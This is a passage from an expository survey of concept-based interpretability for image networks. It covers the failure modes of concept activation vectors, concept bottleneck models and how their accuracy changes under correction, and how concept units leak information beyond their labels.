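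*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead merges the CAVs from all layers into one vector and projects it back into each layer. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, this cut the standard deviation of the score across layers from 0.218 to 0.019. But training directly penalizes differences between the layers' scores, so some of this agreement is built in. The merged vectors also did little to separate related concepts. In one network, "striped" and "zigzagged" both had a mean score of 0.597 for zebras, and in another "zigzagged" scored higher.

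### Concepts tied to a place in the image

In image networks, a CAV usually has a separate set of weights for each position in the layer's grid. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the weights for the right side may be close to zero, so that side contributes almost nothing to the derivative. A CAV named "striped" would then represent only stripes on the left.

Nicolson and colleagues detected this dependence on location by mapping the length of the CAV's block of weights for each image position. They also deliberately used this dependence to show that a network treated the same pattern differently in different places. The network was trained to recognize "striped triangles on the left". CAVs made from stripes on the left had high scores, whereas those made from stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from random vectors. An even map doesn't rule out the problem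 if it averages many CAVs, because their individual biases can cancel out.

### The choice of example pictures

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) made CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-classification network, once with pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once with pictures from the Pascal dataset. If the two datasets captured the same concepts, the two vectors for each concept should point in similar directions. The average cosine similarity between them was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The two vectors for "rock" had a similarity of −0.024, although both detected rocks fairly well.

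Two analysts who take their example pictures from different datasets could test nearly unrelated directions under the same concept name. This may be because the datasets differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those from ADE20k. The distractor problem may also contribute, since many different directions can separate the same concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend example pictures that resemble the network's training data, but concede that few large datasets have concept labels.

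A CAV also depends on the counterexamples, the pictures without the concept. When the CAV is a difference of means, shifting the mean of the counterexamples moves it just as much as shifting the mean of the concept examples. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor et al. (2025) point out that analysts choose the counterexamples rather arbitrarily, and show that someone could exploit this to manipulate the vector. The concept pictures can be manipulated too. He et al. applied an existing attack that subtly alters pictures of dotted things so that their activations resemble those of striped things. At one layer, the score of "dotted" for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96, although the network had not changed. With the merged vectors, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

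Some concepts may also be too hard for the network to recognize. People who explain "bathroom" by "bathtub" usually assume that the network recognizes bathtubs first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a standard network's activations to recognize concepts, and compared their accuracy with that of trained networks on the classes the concepts are used to explain. The median score, out of 100%, was 7.6% for concepts in a widely used collection and 37.5% for scene classes. For a dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. One concept method explained "bathroom" by toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, but all of these were harder to learn than "bathroom", so a vector for "bathtub" might be detecting bathrooms instead.

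The comparison favours the classes because the networks were fully trained to recognize them, while the concepts were learned with only a linear classifier. The low accuracy is still relevant because a CAV is also a linear classifier on a network trained for something else. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain.

### Random counterexamples

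Each random draw of counterexamples gives a slightly different CAV, even when the draws come from the same source. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* describes how an analyst might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Using more random pictures makes the CAV more stable but often not the score, because small changes in the CAV can still flip the sign of derivatives that are near zero.

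For a stable direction, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends computing a difference of means from as many random pictures as possible. For a stable score, it recommends splitting the pictures among many runs and averaging their scores, since the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues instead advise using every example for a single CAV, but they also replace the count of signs with a smooth score. Under their statistical model, that score can match the average of many runs with about a third less variance.

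Splitting the examples also weakens real effects. Suppose a picture's true derivative is positive and equal to the standard error of an estimate made from all the examples. That estimate will be positive 84% of the time. If the analyst splits the examples into four sets and uses one per run, the standard error doubles, and each run's estimate is positive only 69% of the time. Averaging more runs of this size would make the score steadier, but it would still centre on 0.69.

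Researchers have moved towards larger samples and simpler vectors. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used in their dumbbell experiment. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026), which studies models that predict where species live, uses differences of means as its vectors and computes each score 500 times. Repetition reduces sampling noise but not the other errors. In the example with two units, more pictures would only make the probe find the wrong direction more consistently.

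### Concepts with no single direction

Sometimes no vector can separate examples of a concept from everything else. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) imagine a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows, whose activations form four clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can identify each animal, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The SmartVault predictor that represents a diamond by the equality of two variables has the same geometry.

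Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region. Their classifier checks whether a new activation is closer to the examples with the concept or those without, so the region can have a curved boundary or several separate parts. A region has no single direction to differentiate along, so their score, TCAR, is the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region.

Unlike TCAV, TCAR doesn't test whether the network uses the concept. If the activations for every zebra picture fall in the "striped" region, the TCAR score is 1, even if the later layers don't use stripes. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that TCAR scores agree better than TCAV scores with people's labels of which classes have which concepts. This is evidence that TCAR is better at reading concepts from activations, but it doesn't show that the network classifies zebras by their stripes.

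### Do the usual checks catch these errors?

Defenders of CAVs can reply that good practice already includes significance tests, and that controlled datasets reveal when the method fails. Nicolson and colleagues say that their findings are not a reason to stop using CAVs, and recommend checking several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts and mapping the weights by position.

The significance test catches sampling noise, as when it rejected "dotted" for zebras. But it only checks whether the scores differ consistently from those of random directions. A probe that finds (0.71, −0.71) in every run always gives a score of 0, so the false result would pass the test.

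Controlled datasets are useful because they show how a method behaves when researchers know the right answer, and they have exposed many of the errors described here. But success on one network doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, TCAV failed on every vision transformer that Rahman and colleagues tested.

Nicolson and colleagues tested their recommendations on a network that detects melanoma. They made CAVs for medical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular streaks. The probes were only 50% to 65% accurate when the counterexamples were random images, and 60% to 75% accurate when they were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. With both kinds of counterexample, many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers, and the irregular features counted towards a melanoma prediction, as a dermatologist would expect.

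"Regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" should be opposites, but with the second set of counterexamples, their CAVs were often more similar to each other than to the CAVs for unrelated concepts, probably because both used the same counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores, even though the scores had looked plausible and consistent. They could spot the problem because they knew how the two concepts should relate, which analysts may not know for less familiar concepts.

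## What does a concept bottleneck model gain by building the concepts in?

Ordinary training doesn't require a network to keep a separate variable for "bone spur" or "curved beak", which is one reason good CAVs are hard to find. The designers of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) choose the concepts before training and reserve one number inside the network for each. But someone has to label the training examples with those concepts, and the list has to include the concepts the task needs.

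*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its current form. Systems from around 2009 had recognized faces and animals by predicting their attributes first, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues tested whether a modern network could base its predictions only on such concepts and stay accurate, and whether people could then correct its mistakes.

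### Training the two parts

A CBM computes its output as ŷ = f(g(x)). The function g turns the input x, such as the pixels of an x-ray, into k numbers, one per concept, and f predicts the answer from those k numbers alone. Koh and colleagues build a CBM by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to k units and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict the label for its concept. These labels are needed only in training, because the model then predicts the concepts itself.

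There are two kinds of loss. L_Y measures how far the output is from the right answer, and L_C measures how far a predicted concept is from its label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

- Independent: train g to predict the concept labels, and separately train f to predict the answer from the true labels. At test time, f has to work with g's imperfect predictions for the first time.
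- Sequential: train g first, then train f on g's predictions, so that f can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
- Joint: train both at once to minimize L_Y + λ × (the sum of L_C over all concepts).

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to task errors in the joint loss. Suppose a change to g would reduce the task loss by 0.05 but add 0.2 to the total concept loss. With λ = 0.1, the change lowers the joint loss by 0.03, so training would tend towards it. With λ = 1, the change raises the joint loss by 0.15, so training would tend away from it. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network whose bottleneck units need not correspond to the concepts. As λ becomes very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

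### Knees and birds

The first test used 36,369 knee x-rays from a long-running study of osteoarthritis. The task was to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The ten concepts were findings that radiologists use to assign that grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second test used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Its concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

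| Model | X-ray grade: root-mean-square error | Birds: share of species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 |

On x-rays, the joint and sequential bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the standard network, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. X-ray grading suits these models because the medical definition of the grade already refers to the concepts. Even so, Koh and colleagues dropped eight rare findings, such as cysts, because there were too few examples to learn them and including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

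On birds, the bottleneck did reduce accuracy somewhat. Joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy because it can adjust the concepts to help identify the species.

Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes on the standard networks, as Kim and colleagues had done. On birds, the probes got about 9% of the concept labels wrong, and the bottleneck models got about 3% wrong. On x-rays, the concept error was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the bottleneck. So if people know in advance which concepts they want, training the network on them gives a more accurate readout than looking for them after training.

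The way the birds were labelled makes the 3% less impressive than it sounds. A single crowdworker, usually not a bird expert, labelled each photograph, and workers could disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. To remove this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same 112 labels, even if the bird's wings are out of view. A model can score perfectly by recognizing the species and reproducing its attributes.

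Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much this matters. The species-wide labels agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. The best classifier they trained to name the species from a photograph's own concept labels was right 37.5% of the time, whereas the joint model of Koh and colleagues was right about 80% of the time. The individual labels are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but a gap this large suggests that much of the accuracy on birds comes from information that the concept labels don't contain.

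### Correcting one x-ray

An intervention overwrites a predicted concept and lets the model recompute its output. With made-up numbers, it could go like this:

1. The first part of the model, g, reads the x-ray and outputs ten numbers, including 2 for a bone spur and 1 for joint-space narrowing.
2. The second part, f, turns the ten numbers into a severity grade of 2.1.
3. A radiologist looks at the image, sees that the supposed spur is an artifact, and changes the 2 to 0.
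4. f runs again on the edited list and outputs 1.4. g does not run again, so the other nine numbers stay the same.

The radiologist has learned that the spur added 0.7 to this patient's grade. This is a more direct test of whether the model uses a concept than TCAV, which measures the effect of a tiny step along a direction that may not represent the concept. Koh and colleagues point out that even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change a network's activations so that only one concept changes. In a CBM, a person can do this by editing one number.

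The edit changes a number in the model, but it does not show what would happen if the knee itself changed. For example, swelling might be a reliable sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could then improve the predicted grade, although reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by replacing the model's concept predictions with the true labels, starting with the concepts whose correction had helped most on a separate set of x-rays. Correcting just two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the labels came from a single radiologist, so a radiologist and a model might do better together than either would alone, though Koh and colleagues say that establishing this would take careful studies with people.

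How well corrections work depends on how the model was trained. The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best once all ten concepts were correct, because its second part had been trained on true concept labels. In a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error. The model's concept values had drifted away from the labels and f had been fitted to those shifted values, so inserting the true ones didn't help. For reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain, replacing f with a linear layer also made corrections less useful, even though accuracy beforehand was similar.

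Bird models are harder to correct. Their second part takes unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so a person cannot just enter "yes" or "no". Koh and colleagues instead set a score to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and the 5th for "no", and corrected related attributes, such as all the wing colours, together. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of attributes. When they gave the second part probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 0.199 to 0.224. These results are optimistic because the corrections came from a simulated helper that never made mistakes and took its answers from the species-wide labels.

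People have time to check only some of a model's concepts. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that chooses which ones to ask about for each image. It favours concepts that the model predicts with low confidence and that would change its answer, and weighs this against the effort of asking. With five questions per image, the method was 5–10% more accurate than competing methods on birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays.

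### Swapped backgrounds

A bottleneck might also stop a network from relying on irrelevant parts of a picture. To test this, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and gave each species its own type of background, which they changed between training and testing. For example, all robins might appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test.

The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the joint and independent bottlenecks each misclassified 48.2%. In training, the background perfectly predicted the species, and the standard network learned to use it. The background predicted individual concepts poorly because many species share each attribute, so a concept such as "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds.

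The bottleneck models were still wrong far more often than on ordinary photographs, and their concept errors roughly doubled, to about 7%. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and warn that robustness depends on both the concepts and the type of change. If every bird with a hooked beak had appeared over the sea in training, the model could have learned to predict "hooked beak" from the sea.

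Corrections can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) replaced f with a sum of small decision trees that suggests which concepts to check. On the swapped backgrounds, this model was as accurate after seven rounds of corrections, with up to three concepts in each, as a linear model was after thirty rounds.

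### What happens when a concept is missing?

Real concept lists are rarely complete, and corrections can't supply a concept that isn't on the list. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, demonstrate this with pictures of two types of fictional robots that differ in their body parts. They wrote the rule that determines the type, so they know exactly which concepts matter. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A CBM with all the relevant concepts started at 84.5% and reached 92.0% when a perfect helper corrected it.

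They then gave the CBM the concepts that annotators would have listed after seeing only the training robots, which had six of the ten foot shapes. In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the other four. All the foot concepts were false for these robots, so a helper could not enter whether their feet were pointed or flat. Even with every listed concept corrected, the CBM was right about only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was 85.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

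The simplest remedy is a side channel, which gives f some information directly from the input. Koh and colleagues suggest this for incomplete concept lists but warn that it prevents users from cleanly correcting a single concept. If the radiologist deletes the bone spur, the side channel may still pass f information about the same white patch on the x-ray. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tried a similar approach and found that adding unlabelled units to the bottleneck made corrections much less effective. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) add a training penalty for relying on the side channel, which lets designers choose how much interpretability to give up for accuracy.

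### Bottlenecks made from concept vectors

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) converts a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. The method makes a CAV for each concept from about 50 pairs of pictures, which can come from another dataset. If a is the network's activation for an image and v is a CAV of length 1, the image's score for that concept is a · v. A simple linear model then predicts the class from the scores. This avoids labelling the training data with concepts, but any fault in a CAV affects the scores. For example, if the vector for "necktie" also points towards beards, a beard will raise the necktie score.

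For incomplete lists, they add a residual, a second linear model that reads the whole activation:

output = (prediction from the concept scores) + r(a)

They train r only after fixing the concept part, so that it learns to make up for what the concepts miss.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 classes | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
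| Bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions, first dataset | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions, second dataset | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The first two rows show accuracy, and the skin-lesion rows show the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that eight concepts were enough to match the original network on both skin datasets. That is generous for one of them, where the bottleneck model scored 0.736 and the original network scored 0.821.

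Correcting a concept score changes only the first term of the output. The residual is still computed from the original activation, which may contain the evidence that led to the mistake. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly changed the prediction when the concept part was wrong, but they warn that it may dominate if the concept list is poor. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested the residual in cases where corrections had worked badly and found that it improved accuracy only slightly. Fine-tuning the original network to respond to corrections made the corrections more effective.

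Yuksekgonul and colleagues put more emphasis on editing the model itself than on interventions, which each fix one prediction. Someone who notices that the model relies on a misleading concept can change that concept's weight, which alters every later prediction. In a user study, such edits improved performance under new conditions without any retraining.

### Concepts as vectors

In a concept embedding model, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replace each concept's single number with a vector. From the image, the network computes one vector for the concept being present, c⁺, and another for it being absent, c⁻, along with a probability p that it is present. It then passes on the mixture

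c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

If the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.1 and a birder can see that the wings are black, the birder sets p to 1, which changes the mixture from 10% c⁺ and 90% c⁻ to pure c⁺. During training, the method makes such corrections at random so that f learns to respond to them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the models were about as accurate as ordinary networks or better, and gained more from corrections than standard CBMs did.

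But the network computes both vectors from the image, so they can carry information about much more than the wings. Setting p to 1 selects a vector without removing that information. Saralajew and colleagues found that a concept embedding model named 76.9% of bird species correctly, compared with 69.7% for a classifier given only its concept probabilities. When they trained both on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. Someone who checks the probabilities therefore doesn't see everything that affects the answer.

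Later versions are designed to make corrections more effective. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) trains the model to benefit from corrections. After corrections to randomly chosen concepts, this model was significantly more accurate than competing models, even when the list of concepts was incomplete. *V-CEM* (2025) changes how the model forms its concept vectors, and the resulting model responds better than the original design to corrections on images unlike those in training.

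Extra capacity may not make up for a missing concept. With the incomplete list for the robots, Skirzyński and colleagues' concept embedding model reached 87.6% after every correction, still just below the ordinary network. Its vectors contained the missing information, since a probe trained on robots with the new feet could tell from the vectors whether the feet were pointed or flat with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on the familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The model represented the new feet in a form that its second part had not learned to use.

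### How accurate are bottlenecks now?

How far concept bottleneck models fall behind unrestricted models depends heavily on the underlying image network. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared bottlenecks with linear probes that predict the class directly from the same image network. With an older network, the bottleneck scored 85.5% on 100 object classes, against 91.3% for the probe, and 35.4% on 365 types of scene, against 47.3%. With the strongest network tested, the gap on the object classes shrank to half a percentage point, 96.1% against 96.6%.

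A bottleneck can be more accurate than an unrestricted network when its concepts suit the task, as the earlier knee x-ray results showed. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports that on six datasets, bottlenecks with few concepts and no manual labels match or outperform the unrestricted models they learn from. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still treats an unrestricted network's accuracy as the upper limit for a bottleneck.

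High accuracy is weak evidence that a model uses its concepts as intended. Tapli and colleagues replaced a bottleneck's concepts with random strings of letters, and the model still classified objects with above 85% accuracy. Both of its parts were linear, so together they worked like an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts were called. When they put a nonlinear step before the concepts, using random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

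*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works on CBMs and finds no standard benchmark for how well models ground and use their concepts. Over 80% of the works deal only with images, and systematic tests of corrections by real users are rare. The helper's mistakes can greatly reduce the benefit of corrections. In the robot experiments, with results from the complete and incomplete lists combined, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept achieved 42% of the improvement that a perfect helper did. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time achieved only 11%, because its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

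Building the concepts in can help a model in ways other than raising its accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues also trained models to check completed Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The models could leave difficult boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on those they judged themselves. The CBM could judge 79.8% of the boards itself, and the ordinary network only 2.6%. This is probably because the CBM learned to check each row, column and block separately, while the ordinary network had to learn the whole task at once.

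The CBM's advantage shrank when the images were harder to read. Accuracy on each concept fell by only a few points, but a single mistake among the 27 concepts can change how a board is classified. The share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half, and the share that the CBM classified correctly fell to 58.8%.

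## Why do concept layers carry more information than their concepts?

Saralajew and colleagues found that the joint bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues names bird species far more accurately than the concept labels for individual photographs can explain. The second part of that model receives only the values of the concept units, so any extra information must come through them. The units can carry this information because each value is a number such as 0.83, while a label is only yes or no. Leakage is information about the model's output that a predicted concept carries and the true concept does not.

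### Zebras and tigers

Researchers usually define leakage with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning A, then the mutual information is

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Suppose a dataset is half zebras and half tigers, and a bottleneck model has a single concept, "stripes", whose unit outputs 0.9 for every zebra and 0.7 for every tiger.

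| | True concept | Unit's output | Rounded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Tiger | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Information about the animal | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The rounded outputs match the labels on every picture, so concept accuracy is 100%. H(Y) is 1 bit because the two animals are equally common. The true concept is the same for both animals, so it gives no information about which one is pictured, and I(C; Y) = 1 − 1 = 0. The animal can be determined from the unit's unrounded output, so I(Ĉ; Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

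The second part of the model can learn to output "zebra" when the stripes unit is above 0.8 and "tiger" when it is below, and it will classify every picture correctly. If someone then sets the unit to its true value of 1 for a tiger, which does have stripes, the model outputs "zebra". Making this correct edit on every picture lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

The mutual information does not depend on the size of the gap. Outputs of 0.999 and 0.99 would also carry 1 bit, so a model can leak information with only a small concept loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, an output of p for a concept that is present adds −ln p. The average loss is 0.23 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.7, but less than 0.006 for 0.999 and 0.99. Telling the animals apart can lower the task loss by up to ln 2, or 0.69. Even if the joint loss weights the concept loss by λ = 100, the small gap adds less than 0.6, so it can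 still lower the joint loss, provided that f can learn a sharp enough threshold.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two forms of leakage:

- Task leakage: a unit reveals more about the output than its true concept does, so I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).
- Inter-concept leakage: a unit reveals more about another concept than its own true concept does, so I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

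The stripes example is task leakage. The other kind occurs between concepts. Birds with black wings often have black tails too, so the color of the wings gives some information about the tail. Only information beyond that counts as leakage. If the "black wings" unit carries this extra information, correcting the unit may also change what the model infers about the tail.

These comparisons can miss some leakage. A unit that predicts its own concept badly loses some information about the output, and leaked information can offset that loss, leaving the total unchanged. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) uses a stricter condition, that a unit should carry no further information about the input once the true concept is known. Ordinary concept training does not enforce this, because it requires each unit to encode its concept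 but does not limit what else the unit encodes. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole input.

### The first demonstrations

Joint training is an obvious possible cause of leakage, because the task loss acts directly on the concept units. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also occurs with sequential training, which finishes training the concept units before the second part of the model starts to learn the task.

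A model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and its two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The dataset contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every picture and carried 0 bits of information. The model was right 69% of the time, whereas a model that used only the concepts should have been right half the time.

A predicted probability depends on how far a picture lies from the unit's boundary between "yes" and "no", so two pictures that are both clearly "not a four" can still get slightly different probabilities. In this dataset, those differences roughly preserved each picture's position along the direction in which the pictures varied most. That position alone was enough to predict whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

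The effect was even clearer in a simulated dataset. The true concept labels predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy, and the model predicted the concepts with 87.0% accuracy. The model's concept outputs predicted the answer with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the original features. Without leakage, one would expect less than 74.5%, because some of the predicted concepts were wrong. When Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the concept outputs into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%, so the amount of leakage depended partly on a technical choice unrelated to the concepts.

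They also tried meaningless concepts. Each one was a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values, and a picture's label for that concept was the side it fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even, this time using only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no labels | Accuracy from predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
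| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The difference between the two columns is due to leakage. The rise in the middle column comes instead from information in the true labels themselves. The answers to enough arbitrary yes-or-no questions will describe a picture well enough to solve the task, which fits Tapli and colleagues' finding that a bottleneck can classify objects with random strings as concepts.

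### A missing concept and a free unit

Leakage tends to be worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues made a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. They trained a joint model with units for only two of the concepts. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but half the time they differ and the answer depends on the third. Using only the true values of two concepts, a model can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy, but this one exceeded 90%.

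In the model with only two concepts, information about the third had spread across both units. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how well each unit ranked examples by the third concept, using the area under the ROC curve. Both units scored about 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5, though the concepts were unrelated in the data. A model with all three concepts mixed them less, but each unit still scored between 0.63 and 0.67 for the other two concepts, compared with almost 1 for its own.

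When the model had an extra unit with no label, that unit did not consistently learn the missing concept across repeated runs, and the two named units still scored about 0.7 for it. The training loss does not reward the model for keeping the information in one unit.

Another possible remedy is to make the units uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that does this and could still predict any of the concepts from any of the representations. Two variables can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other. For example, if a is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then a and a² have zero correlation, although a determines a².

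### Measuring leakage in a trained model

Mutual information is easy to calculate for two animals, but for continuous outputs researchers can only estimate it or use a substitute. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. By this measure, leakage is 50 percentage points for the zebras and tigers, and at least 15 for the task with a missing concept.

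This measure is easy to understand, but it misses leakage that doesn't raise accuracy, such as the mixing in Mahinpei and colleagues' complete model. It also requires the best possible accuracy, which is rarely known outside simulations. On the bird photographs, the result depends on which labels count as true. The species-wide labels carry much more information about the species than the labels for individual photographs do, so the same model appears to leak less when measured against them.

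*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) traces this difficulty to an implicit assumption in bottleneck models that, once the concepts are known, the input provides no further information about the output. When that is false, the input contains useful information that the true concepts lack, and any of it that passes through a concept unit improves the prediction.

In a more practical test, Skirzyński and colleagues used their robot benchmark to train models on three sets of concepts that software had chosen or labelled. They then replaced the models' concept predictions with the true values. On the set with machine-made labels, correcting all the uncertain concepts lowered the standard bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

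To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the model's own predictions to 0 or 1, so that 0.8, for example, became 1. Rounding doesn't change any yes-or-no answer, but accuracy still fell by a similar amount, so the models had relied on the exact numbers. When people had chosen and labelled the concepts, by contrast, every type of model gained more from true values than from its own rounded answers. Leakage may still have been present, but it no longer outweighed the benefit of correcting mistakes.

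Corrections barely changed the accuracy of the concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector. On the machine-labelled set, it was 84.8% both before and after. But the procedure corrected only uncertain concepts, and this model had any for only about 5% of the robots. The test therefore can't show much about how the model uses its concepts, and the stable accuracy isn't evidence of a clean bottleneck.

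### Yes-or-no concepts

The most direct remedy is to round every prediction before the second part receives it. The zebra and the tiger then both produce a 1, which removes the leak. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* gives figures for what is lost by rounding. The animal dataset in this comparison has 85 attributes, such as stripes.

| Model | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on animals |
|---|---|---|
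| Unrestricted network | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| Joint training, probabilities | 0.708 | 0.876 |
| Joint training, yes-or-no values | 0.650 | 0.853 |
| Independent training, probabilities | 0.639 | 0.852 |
| Independent training, yes-or-no values | 0.644 | 0.836 |

All four bird bottlenecks in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* predicted 95.6% of the concepts correctly, but the joint model with probabilities was about six points better than the others at naming the species. This suggests that its advantage came from leakage. Rounding the probabilities made almost no difference to the independently trained bird model, because its second part was trained on true yes-or-no labels and so hadn't learned to use finer differences between probabilities.

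Rounding doesn't remove every leak, because a unit can also pass on information through its mistakes. If the "stripes" unit output "no" for every tiger, it would still carry 1 bit about the animal but be wrong about half the pictures. Joint training can favour such mistakes when the weight on concept errors is low.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) try to recover the lost accuracy by other means. They observe that training the second part on probabilities improves its predictions but corrupts the concepts and makes corrections less reliable. They attribute the accuracy gap to an insufficient list of concepts and a concept predictor that is too simple.

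Havasi and colleagues address the second fault by predicting concepts one after another, so that each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. If the model has predicted that a bird's wings are black, for example, it can use this to predict the colour of the tail. In the comparison above, a model of this type reached 0.761 on birds, better than the leaky joint model. To address the first fault, they add a side channel, but this means that correcting the concepts once again doesn't control everything the second part receives.

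### Penalties on extra information

Designers can add a penalty to the training loss instead of rounding. Almudévar and colleagues give each unit a target of +3 if its concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty is the squared distance between the unit's output and its target. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the output.

The noise matters because a unit without it can carry a full bit even when its two outputs differ only slightly. On the scale Almudévar and colleagues use, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 become about 2.2 and 0.85. With the noise added, even the best possible rule would tell the zebra from the tiger only 75% of the time. The penalty pulls both outputs towards 3, and once the gap between them has shrunk to 0.1, the best rule is right only 52% of the time.

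Fixed targets also make corrections better defined. An ordinary unit would need an infinite output to give a probability of exactly 1, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of its training values. With the penalty, a person can enter +3 for "present", and the second part was trained on similar values. But a successful penalty also removes whatever the unit's concept doesn't cover, including information the task needs if the list of concepts is incomplete.

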